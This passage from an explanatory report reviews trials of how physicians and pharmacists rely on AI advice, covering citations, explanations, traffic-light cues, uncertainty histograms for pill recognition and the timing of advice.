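How much of the improvement came from CORA is less certain. Every physician answered first alone and then with help, so some might have corrected their mistakes just by looking at the question again. The bottom row of the table gives some reason to doubt this, because when the physician and CORA were both wrong, none of the 44 answers improved on the second look. Those questions were probably harder than average, though. The study also had no group that read the passages without CORA's answer, so it cannot separate the benefit of the answer from the benefit of the passages.

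The questions also favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues drew them from a pool for which the system had rated its own search results sufficient, less than half of the original question set. However, Llama-4 Scout was not the strongest model they tried, and with GPT-5 in its place, CORA got 93.0% of the questions in that pool right. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for physicians to catch, but the study doesn't show whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

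### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations are supposed to let a clinician check an answer against its source. In the CORA study, they were on average a useful guide to whether an answer was right. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions. When a majority thought that at least one citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw no support. Physicians therefore had good reason to give more weight to answers that seemed supported.

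The same habit failed badly when CORA's answer was wrong. Physicians kept only 8 of their 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but 23 of 25 when they saw no support for it.

These groups are small, so the true size of the difference is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 53% for the 8 out of 23, and about 79% to 100% for the 23 out of 25. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

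A bigger problem is that the study did not randomise whether citations supported CORA's answers. Physicians judged this themselves after seeing the answer. A physician who was already wavering might have read a vague passage generously, while one sure of their own answer might have dismissed it. The physician's confidence could then explain both the rating and the final answer, and the citation might have had little effect on the decision. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but that cannot guarantee they did so. The researchers propose a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

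Still, a citation could mislead. Suppose an AI system recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for an 83-year-old man who weighs 75 kg and has normal kidneys, and it cites the line in the prescribing information that lists age 80 or more as a criterion for the lower dose. The quotation is genuine and concerns the right drug and age group, but the lower dose requires two of three criteria. He meets only one, so he should get 5 mg. A pharmacist who checks only that the source exists and mentions his age group would miss the error.

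To avoid this mistake, she would have to ask whether the passage rules out the other dose. Chanda and colleagues suggest software that labels whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, and warns when the search found little of use. Both ideas are sensible, but the software would have to label sources reliably. If the AI wrongly labelled the line about age as proof, it would make matters worse.

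Teaching clinicians to reject any answer without a supportive citation would not help either. In 75 cases, the physician saw no support and exactly one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right. CORA was right in 50 of these cases, but physicians accepted its answer in only 17 of those 50. They resisted its wrong advice very well in this group partly because they resisted most of its advice.

### Good advice that clinicians leave unused

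Earlier trials found that clinicians often benefit less from an AI system than they could. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that GPT-4 performed strongly on its own in the same experiment.

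Training may help clinicians get more out of AI advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which all the physicians were first trained in AI. Those who could then consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. This gain is much larger than the one Goh and colleagues found. The training might explain it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians without the model also scored far lower than their counterparts in the earlier study, which left more room for improvement.

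Even so, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who were using it. Under-reliance may not explain the whole gap, since a physician can also lose points by asking a poor question or not consulting the model at all. But physicians tend to hold on to their first ideas. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of the medical AI system AMIE, the researchers noted that clinicians tended to anchor on the diagnoses they had listed without help. In interviews, clinicians described filtering out suggestions they thought wrong or irrelevant. Such filtering protects patients from bad suggestions, but it can also remove the correct diagnosis.

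### Whether training protects against wrong advice

A course that teaches physicians to use AI more might also teach them to spot its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 44 physicians who had taken such a course. Each had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

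The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

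Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received the flawed advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points.

The 14-point average difference probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Half of the recommendations in the second group were flawed, so if the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were unaffected, the loss among those who did was nearer 40 points. These estimates are rough and depend on both assumptions.

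The average loss in practice would be much smaller, because few clinicians would use a system that was wrong half the time. If a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and 1 recommendation in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points. A small average does not reduce the harm to a patient whose diagnosis is wrong.

Physicians in the trial remained vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training, so a training certificate does not prove that someone can oversee an AI system. The trial does not show that the training failed, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

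Knowing the clinical task well may protect clinicians from wrong AI advice more than knowing about AI in general. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

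A small simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that residents with more training were much less susceptible. This makes sense because a clinician who knows what the answer should look like can compare the advice with it. But the most experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, and a newly qualified pharmacist looking at an unfamiliar cancer drug would have far less relevant experience than they did.

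Physicians may behave differently with real patients than in experiments with written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that looked for signs of physicians adopting AI-written assessments in their own notes. A computer program did little better than guessing at telling the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial provides little evidence about how physicians respond to wrong recommendations, because the researchers did not plant any. The comparison of notes could also miss a physician who copied one dangerous suggestion a month.

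### What explanations can do

If clinicians cannot tell which AI advice is wrong, explanations of that advice might help. They could show a radiologist that a model had relied on the wrong part of an image, or a pharmacist that it had used a patient's outdated weight. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 and early 2023, after US regulators had called for AI models to include explanations for roughly the same reason.

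The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had used.

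Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered 2.3 points (the figures are rounded), with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. These explanations may have helped modestly, but they fell far short of undoing the harm from the biased models.

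For the model that relied on age, these heatmaps did contain the clue, because they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in older people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, realise that the model was in effect estimating the patient's age, and conclude that its prediction was unreliable. Few clinicians would work through those steps during an ordinary shift. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

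A written explanation is easier to read, but a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong dose, and the wording may give no sign of the error. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In the apixaban example, "5 mg is appropriate because the patient weighs more than 60 kg" is clear and follows the rule, but it is wrong because the weight is four years old.

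Recent results fit this account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the 200-participant experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where explanations affected how often people took up right advice but not how often they resisted wrong advice.

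Explanations seem better at reducing under-reliance than over-reliance. That is still useful, because the physicians in the CORA study rejected 61 correct answers and might have accepted some of them if given a good explanation. But a vendor who offers explanations as a safeguard against the AI's errors is claiming a benefit that experiments have mostly not found.

Explanations are most likely to help when they point to something the clinician can check quickly, such as the date of a recorded weight. A paragraph on the pharmacology of apixaban gives a pharmacist more to read but nothing to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that reviewers of the wider literature have found that deference rises as advice gets harder to verify. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and methods that make people think harder among the approaches with positive results. They report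 no effect from two common kinds of explanation, those based on similar examples and those based on the features that most influenced the model. Twenty of their 22 studies used laypeople, so their findings may not carry over to pharmacists.

### A warning light beside the advice

A system can tell clinicians when to be suspicious of its advice instead of explaining the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, reported in a June preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A behavioural nudge changes how choices appear to steer people without restricting them. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and both groups saw the same ones.

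One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic-light rating for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour would depend on the average of confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between. Green lights also came with the standard warning that AI can be wrong.

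The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. This result doesn't show how much of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial the cues would reverse. The earlier trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, while this one gave everyone the same flawed advice, and the two used different versions of ChatGPT.

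The trial tested the two cues together, so its results can't show which of them worked. There is reason to expect more from the traffic light because it changes from case to case. If red appears mainly beside wrong recommendations, it can help physicians both reject wrong advice and accept right advice. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more cautious in general but can't show which recommendations deserve the caution. General caution would lead them to reject more advice, both right and wrong. The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so they don't show whether physicians resisted the errors better, made better use of the sound advice, or both.

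The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in a clinic. The researchers had altered recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating them. It had a good chance of detecting an answer that differed from the one it would have given. Its own mistakes would be harder for it to detect, and the other two models might share them if they were trained on similar texts. Adding models from other companies makes shared mistakes less likely, but it would not help with an outdated patient weight, because all three models would use the same record.

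## Showing the pharmacist how uncertain the AI is

The traffic light in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues reduced each confidence estimate to one of three colours. A team at the University of Michigan gave pharmacists a more detailed graph of how much an image model's predictions varied, and tested whether it helped them with product verification. The team compared two aids built on the same model. Black-box AI shows only its verdict on the pills, while uncertainty-aware AI also shows its confidence. Thirty pharmacists took part between January and May 2023, and the team reported their decisions, eye movements and trust in three papers.

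### Fifty runs on one photograph

The model uses a photograph of the pills in a vial to predict which product they are. The US Food and Drug Administration gives every product a National Drug Code, so one maker's 2.5 mg methotrexate tablet has a different code from its 10 mg tablet. The model is built on ResNet-34, a 34-layer image-recognition network, and produces a probability for every code it was trained to recognize.

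A trained network normally gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same photograph. The Michigan team made the output vary with random dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of the network's connections. Each run therefore uses a slightly different network. The whole procedure works like this:

1. Run the photograph through the network with some connections off, and record the probability of each code.
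2. Repeat this until there are 50 sets of probabilities.
3. Average the 50 probabilities for each code, and take the code with the highest average as the prediction.
4. Compare the predicted code with the one on the prescription.
5. Plot the 50 probabilities for the predicted code as a histogram.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* that they used 50 runs to balance the amount of computation against the quality of the approximation.

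The spread of the 50 probabilities provides information that the average does not. Suppose that for one photograph, every run gives the predicted code a probability of 0.60. For another, 30 runs give 0.95 and 20 give 0.075. The average is 0.60 both times, but the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) is 0 for the first photograph and 0.875 for the second. The second prediction depends heavily on which connections are off. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, which applied the method to photographs of the retina in 2017, draws the same distinction between a single probability and a distribution of them.

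Researchers disagree about whether this spread should be called uncertainty. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* (2020) used the method and found it practical, but acknowledged that the term is controversial. The main limitation for a pharmacist is that all 50 runs come from one network trained on one set of photographs. If the network did not learn to tell two white round tablets apart, every run may confuse them. The histogram can then be narrow because the runs agree on the wrong pill.

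Most of this model's errors involve look-alike pills. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) used it in a later experiment on when to give advice, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, and 93% of its wrong predictions confused products of the same colour and shape. Pharmacists also find such pills hard to tell apart, so they and the model probably make some of the same errors.

### Checkmarks and a histogram

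*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes three rounds of focus groups, held in 2021 and 2022, in which eight pharmacists helped to design the display. The pharmacists described working through a mental checklist and wanted to see which items the software had checked. Some thought showing a probability would help, while others feared that colleagues would interpret the same figure differently.

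Both aids in the trial showed four boxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The uncertainty-aware version added the histogram. A green peak meant the predicted code had a consistently high probability across the 50 runs, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant the results varied between runs.

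All four boxes depend on one prediction. The software looks up the recorded features of the product it has predicted and compares them with those of the product on the prescription. If the model mistakes a 10 mg tablet for the prescribed 2.5 mg one, all four boxes turn green, including the one for the imprint, even if the photograph clearly shows a different imprint. A pharmacist who doesn't know this could reasonably take the four green boxes for four separate inspections and trust them too much.

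The focus-group prototype also showed a picture of the product the model ranked second most likely, and it marked predictions below a set threshold as "unsure", a simple form of abstention. The trial left out both features. The picture seems particularly promising for look-alike pills, because it would show the pharmacist which product to rule out.

### What 30 pharmacists decided

Lester and colleagues randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to each aid. Every pharmacist checked 100 fills with the aid and 100 without it, in random order. For each fill, they compared a photograph of the vial with a reference image of the prescribed product and clicked "accept" or "reject". The median session lasted 59 minutes. Half of the pharmacists worked in community pharmacies.

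The model's overall accuracy was 98.46%. At that rate, a pharmacist would need about 1,360 checks to see 21 wrong identifications. The researchers wanted that many in 100 checks, so they chose extra photographs the model had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Its advice was right in 82 of the 100 checks, because in three of the 21 errors it misidentified one wrong pill as another and still recommended rejecting it.

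The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision and how long they took. Pharmacists without an aid received no advice, so both rows for each kind of fill show the same unaided figure.

| Pills in the vial | AI's advice | Checks per 100 | No aid | Black-box AI | Uncertainty-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill | Reject (right) | 22 | 81.2%, about 5.8–6.3 s | 91.8%, 6.33 s | 96.1%, 5.41 s |
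| Misfill | Accept (wrong) | 2 | 81.2%, about 5.8–6.3 s | 76.7%, 7.72 s | 83.3%, 5.80 s |
| Right fill | Accept (right) | 60 | 94.6%, about 4.8–5.1 s | 99.2%, 5.08 s | 94.1%, 4.82 s |
| Right fill | Reject (wrong) | 16 | 94.6%, about 4.8–5.1 s | 81.2%, 9.28 s | 86.2%, 7.61 s |
| All | | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The unaided times are ranges inferred from two reported comparisons. Pharmacists were faster with uncertainty-aware AI than with no aid in every case except the last, and they were never faster with black-box AI than with no aid.

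Black-box AI had the highest overall accuracy, but its lead over uncertainty-aware AI was small. Pharmacists made about 86 wrong decisions out of 1,500 with black-box AI and 104 with uncertainty-aware AI, a gap that chance could easily produce. Overall accuracy also weights false rejections (sending back a correct fill) the same as false approvals (accepting a misfill), which are more dangerous. Pharmacists caught about 95% of misfills with uncertainty-aware AI and 91% with black-box AI.

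The comparison with no aid is less reliable than the comparison between the two aids. Both groups saw the same photographs with AI but a different set without it, and the unaided set may have been harder. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (2021) gives some reason to suspect this, citing an earlier simulation in which unaided people detected 88.2% to 94.2% of misfills, well above the 81.2% in the Michigan trial. If pharmacists normally do that well, black-box AI may have helped them much less than the table suggests.

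### Does the histogram protect against wrong approvals?

Lester and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware AI acted as a safeguard against bad advice to approve a misfill. They base this on the second row of the table, where pharmacists correctly rejected 83.3% of such misfills with uncertainty-aware AI and 76.7% with black-box AI. Each aid had 15 users, and each user saw two misfills that the AI approved, so each percentage comes from 30 decisions. The two aids differed by two correct rejections, 25 against 23.

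If pharmacists caught 80% of such misfills with either aid, the number caught in two sets of 30 decisions would still differ by two or more about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 76.7% and 83.3%, the trial would have needed roughly 560 such decisions with each aid. Even that figure is too low, because the calculation treats every decision as independent. Everyone saw the same two misfills, so even a real difference could apply only to those two pairs of pills.

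The histograms make the claim harder to believe. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, report that the histogram indicated high certainty both when the AI wrongly approved a misfill and when it approved a right fill. In this trial, the histogram gave pharmacists no way to tell a wrong approval from a right one and, if anything, should have reassured them.

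Seeing uncertainty on some checks might have made pharmacists more careful on all of them. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected 5.9% of the correct fills that the AI approved, compared with 0.8% for those with black-box AI, even though the histograms for these fills were solid green. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, pharmacists with the histogram followed its advice 13.8% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those without it (last row of the table). This second result doesn't fit Lester and colleagues' suggestion that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more likely to reject a fill, whatever the AI advised.

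Alternatively, some pharmacists may have misunderstood the graph. In a July 2024 draft of the paper, *Effect of uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence models on human reaction time and decision-making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues wrote that the display "may be confusing or misleading to pharmacists". In the published version, they interpret the same extra rejections as caution. Both explanations fit the data, and a few confused pharmacists in a group of 15 could account for much of the difference.

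The pharmacists with black-box AI were also older than those with uncertainty-aware AI (43 on average, compared with 36), and more of them had worked for over 20 years (five, compared with one). Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) reports that older and more experienced pharmacists in a survey of 99 were more inclined to trust automation. Greater trust doesn't always lead to greater reliance, but the age gap could explain two decisions out of 30 as easily as the histogram could.

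The researchers also registered the trial late. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) shows that they first submitted it in January 2025, 20 months after the last participant finished. It lists decision accuracy as a main outcome but doesn't list wrong approvals separately, so readers cannot use it to confirm that the team planned this comparison before seeing the results.

The first row of the table is better evidence for the histogram. When the AI correctly recommended rejecting a misfill, pharmacists with uncertainty-aware AI rejected about 317 out of 330, compared with 303 for those with black-box AI. They accepted about half as many misfills against the AI's advice, 13 instead of 27. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the decisions were independent, but the same few pharmacists made repeated decisions, so it is less certain.

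The histogram may have worked here simply because it was noticeable. In 16 of the 22 correct rejections, it showed a wide spread of mixed colours. A pharmacist could overlook one red cross among three green ticks, but would probably notice when the graph beside them changed colour. One participant reported slowing down when the plot turned red and yellow, and said that "just knowing there's uncertainty" was enough. A large red "reject" sign might have had the same effect without showing any probabilities. Testing the histogram against such a sign would show whether pharmacists benefit from seeing the uncertainty or just from a second warning.

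### Ten thousand ordinary fills

In the trial, 24% of fills and 18% of the AI's advice were wrong. Both rates would be far lower in a pharmacy. To estimate what the results might mean in practice, suppose a pharmacy checks 10,000 fills, 1.5% are misfills, and the AI gives wrong advice on 1.5% of the misfills and 1.5% of the correct fills.

There are then 150 misfills and 9,850 right fills. The AI flags 147.75 of the misfills and approves 2.25. It approves 9,702.25 of the right fills and wrongly flags 147.75. The pharmacists' error rates from the trial give the number of false approvals:

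no aid: 150 × 0.188 ≈ 28

black-box AI: (147.75 × 0.082) + (2.25 × 0.233) ≈ 12.1 + 0.5 ≈ 13

uncertainty-aware AI: (147.75 × 0.039) + (2.25 × 0.167) ≈ 5.8 + 0.4 ≈ 6

The same method gives the number of false rejections:

no aid: 9,850 × 0.054 ≈ 530

black-box AI: (9,702.25 × 0.008) + (147.75 × 0.188) ≈ 78 + 28 ≈ 105

uncertainty-aware AI: (9,702.25 × 0.059) + (147.75 × 0.138) ≈ 572 + 20 ≈ 590

| | False approvals | False rejections |
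|---|---|---|
| No aid | 28 | 530 |
| Black-box AI | 13 | 105 |
| Uncertainty-aware AI | 6 | 590 |

On these figures, black-box AI beats no aid on both counts. Choosing between the two aids means weighing about 7 fewer false approvals against nearly 490 more false rejections, or about 75 extra rejections for each additional misfill caught. At Karia and colleagues' median of 1 minute 22 seconds per task, resolving the extra rejections would take about 11 hours. Uncertainty-aware AI's faster decisions would save less than an hour over the 10,000 checks. The trade-off might be worthwhile for methotrexate but not for a vitamin tablet.

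In this calculation, the claimed protection against wrong approvals also matters little. It accounts for about 0.15 of a misfill in 10,000 fills, because the AI approves so few misfills. Nearly all the false approvals occur when the AI correctly flags a misfill and the pharmacist approves it anyway. A pharmacist who always followed the AI would approve only about 2 misfills and reject about 148 correct fills. At this level of accuracy, the main danger is that pharmacists will dismiss correct warnings.

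The false rejections are the least believable part of the estimate, because pharmacists would probably behave differently in a real pharmacy. By this estimate, a pharmacy that fills 1,300 prescriptions a week would reject about 77 correct fills with uncertainty-aware AI and 69 with no aid. Participants in the trial saw a misfill in almost one in four checks, so they had reason to be suspicious. If only 1.5% of fills were wrong, pharmacists would probably reject fewer correct fills, but they might also miss more misfills, since people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors.

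The AI's approvals would also be much more reliable. In the trial, 2 of its 62 approvals (1 in 31) were wrong, compared with about 1 in 4,300 in the example. Trial participants also learned right after each decision whether it was correct, so they quickly found out that the AI made mistakes. A pharmacist at work might only hear about a false approval if the patient notices it and calls. Seeing fewer mistakes could lead pharmacists to accept more of the AI's good warnings, but also to check its approvals less carefully.

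The assumptions about the AI are uncertain too. The model correctly identified the product in 98.46% of photographs from one mail-order pharmacy. If it misidentifies the pills in a misfill, it falsely approves them only when it mistakes them for the prescribed product. This would be rare if misfills were random, but it could be common if staff and the model tend to confuse the same look-alike pills. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes.

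The unaided figure of 28 may also be too high. If pharmacists detect 88.2% to 94.2% of misfills without help, as in the earlier simulation, they would approve 9 to 18 of the 150, and the 13 for black-box AI would fall in the middle of that range. Participants in the trial also worked at a computer in a quiet room, where they could not tip the tablets out and turn them over. The totals help show which kinds of error matter, but they don't predict what would happen in any particular pharmacy.

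### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of the same 30 pharmacists to see whether they examined the pills or just glanced at the green boxes. The researchers recorded fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one part of the screen.

With either aid, pharmacists looked first at the boxes showing the AI's verdict in about 42% of checks. Seeing the verdict before the pills is the least independent way to use a second check. With no aid, they looked first at the reference image in about three quarters of checks and at the filled vial in the rest.

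The histogram changed where pharmacists looked last. With no aid, they finished on the photograph of the vial in 66% of checks, and with black-box AI in 48%. With uncertainty-aware AI, they finished on the vial in only 24% of checks and on the histogram in 51%. This suggests that many of them inspected the pills first and then used the histogram to settle their decision. The histogram was not reliable enough for this, because it showed just as much confidence for the two misfills that the AI approved as it did for correct verdicts.

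Pharmacists kept looking at the pills, even though between 19% and 26% of all fixations fell on the AI's parts of the screen. They fixated on the vial an average of 4.4 times per check with no aid, 4.3 times with black-box AI and 5.1 times with uncertainty-aware AI. The median time spent looking at it was 0.80 seconds with no aid and with black-box AI, and 0.92 seconds with uncertainty-aware AI. Pharmacists seem to have added the AI's output to their usual inspection, at least during an hour when they knew their eye movements were being recorded.

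Tsai and colleagues interpret the extra time as a mental burden and suggest that the histogram may be too complex for a fairly simple task. But the extra tenth of a second could also be a benefit, because pharmacists spent it looking at the photograph of the vial, which is where they would find a misfill.

Pharmacists with the histogram looked at the vial for longer but made their decisions faster, which is still puzzling. Lester and colleagues timed the whole decision, while Tsai and colleagues added up only the fixations and removed outlying values before reporting medians. Looking at the vial took less than a fifth of the total time, so pharmacists could easily have saved time elsewhere, though neither paper identifies where.

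Pharmacists also looked at the vial longer when the AI's advice was wrong, for a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right. This is weak evidence that they sensed the AI's mistakes, because 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice were recommendations to reject a correct fill, and a red cross next to a pill that looks correct naturally prompts a second look. The other two showed four green boxes next to a misfill, which gives no such prompt, and two checks per person are too few to show whether pharmacists paused over them.

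### Trust after a confident mistake

After each check with an aid, pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues found that those who had seen the histogram trusted the AI more at the end of the session. The evidence for this is thin, because the p-value was 0.04 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

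The changes in trust from one check to the next are more informative. With both aids, trust fell more after the AI's mistakes than it rose after its successes. When the AI wrongly approved a misfill, trust fell significantly more among pharmacists who had the histogram. Kim and colleagues think this is because the histogram made the AI seem confident in its mistake. Pharmacists with the histogram also lost more trust after a wrong approval than after a wrong rejection, while those without it showed no significant difference.

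Losing more trust after the more dangerous mistake is reasonable, but this reaction depended on the feedback that followed every check. Without it, a pharmacist who accepted a misfill would have seen four green boxes and a green histogram and had no reason to think anything was wrong. Their trust might even have gone up, as it did when the AI approved a correct fill. A pharmacy could supply some of the missing feedback by telling staff about misfills caught later, with a picture of what the AI had shown at the time.

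Pharmacists with the histogram also lost trust in the AI when it correctly rejected a misfill, probably because most of these histograms looked uncertain. One participant said that a histogram with many colours made them "even less trusting of the AI tool". Trust rose among pharmacists with black-box AI. Yet those with the histogram followed these recommendations more often, rejecting 96% of the misfills the AI flagged. A manager who saw only the trust ratings might have removed the display that worked better.

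### Other ways to show uncertainty

Other research suggests that confident mistakes are the main weakness of uncertainty displays. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which experts saw a medical model's predictions, first with an uncertainty score and then with an added explanation of where the uncertainty came from. The score alone was not enough to prevent overconfidence. Adding the explanation made the experts more confident in correct predictions with low uncertainty and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

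People seem to be more confident in their own decisions when an AI system appears certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and their confidence differed more between high and low certainty than between right and wrong advice. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they thought they relied on the AI. The link between the AI's certainty and participants' confidence may exist partly because the AI was more certain about easier questions, which participants would also have found easier.

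Some evidence supports these displays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists confidence signals among the features that help clinicians match their trust to an AI system's competence. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines drawn by an AI system on spinal MRI scans. When they could see the system's uncertainty, they trusted the outlines more and spent 39 seconds on each instead of 45. Neither trust nor speed shows whether they still noticed the bad outlines.

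A simpler display might suit a pharmacist better than a histogram. One participant in the Michigan study thought the histogram would be "a little bit too much" for people less comfortable with statistics, although another said trust came quickly with practice. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) liked graphs of the model's predictions, but thought the model would also need to indicate when to trust it.

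A more drastic option is to hide uncertain advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends that AI assistants for clinicians show only recommendations above a confidence threshold, so that clinicians don't have to verify weak ones. This could backfire in product verification. Most of the Michigan model's correct warnings about misfills came with uncertain-looking histograms, so a threshold based on their spread might have hidden many of them, but it would still have shown the two wrong approvals, which looked certain.

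## Whether advice should come before or after the clinician's own judgment

In the Michigan trial of the histogram, Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists often looked at the AI's verdict before looking at the pills. The software could instead hide its verdict until the pharmacist has decided. This would keep the pharmacist's judgment independent, but people who have already decided may be reluctant to change their minds.

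### Three designs and the error each invites

The woman who should get 2.5 mg of apixaban has an out-of-date weight in her record. If the software shows its advice from the start, the pharmacist sees "5 mg suitable" on opening her prescription. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The pharmacist may look for confirmation, find 66 kg in the record and stop there.

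If the advice appears only after a first decision, the pharmacist anchors on their own answer. A pharmacist who forgot the dosing rule and chose 5 mg may keep that dose even when the software correctly recommends 2.5 mg, because changing it means redoing finished work and admitting a mistake.

The software can also compare the two answers and show a message only when they differ, so most checks go through without interruption. But when the software is wrong, the message needlessly calls a correct decision into question. The absence of a message can also mislead, because it means only that the pharmacist and the software agree, and both may have used the old weight.

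### Trust after a needless interruption

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, compared showing AI advice from the start with showing it only after a disagreement. Between April and December 2024, 50 US pharmacists each completed three blocks of 100 product checks, in varying order. One block had no AI. In another, the AI's four checkboxes were on screen from the start. In the third, a message to confirm or change the answer appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's "accept" or "reject". No block showed the advice after every first decision.

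The researchers used the same pill-recognition model as in the histogram trial, with the same 79% accuracy. They again gave feedback and asked for a trust rating out of 100 after each check with AI.

Trust fell most, by an average of 18.11 points, when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist's correct approval. It fell by 15.97 points when the AI's wrong rejection of a correct fill was visible from the start. When the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the fill, no message appeared and the pharmacist learned of the shared mistake afterwards. In that case, trust fell by 10.79 points.

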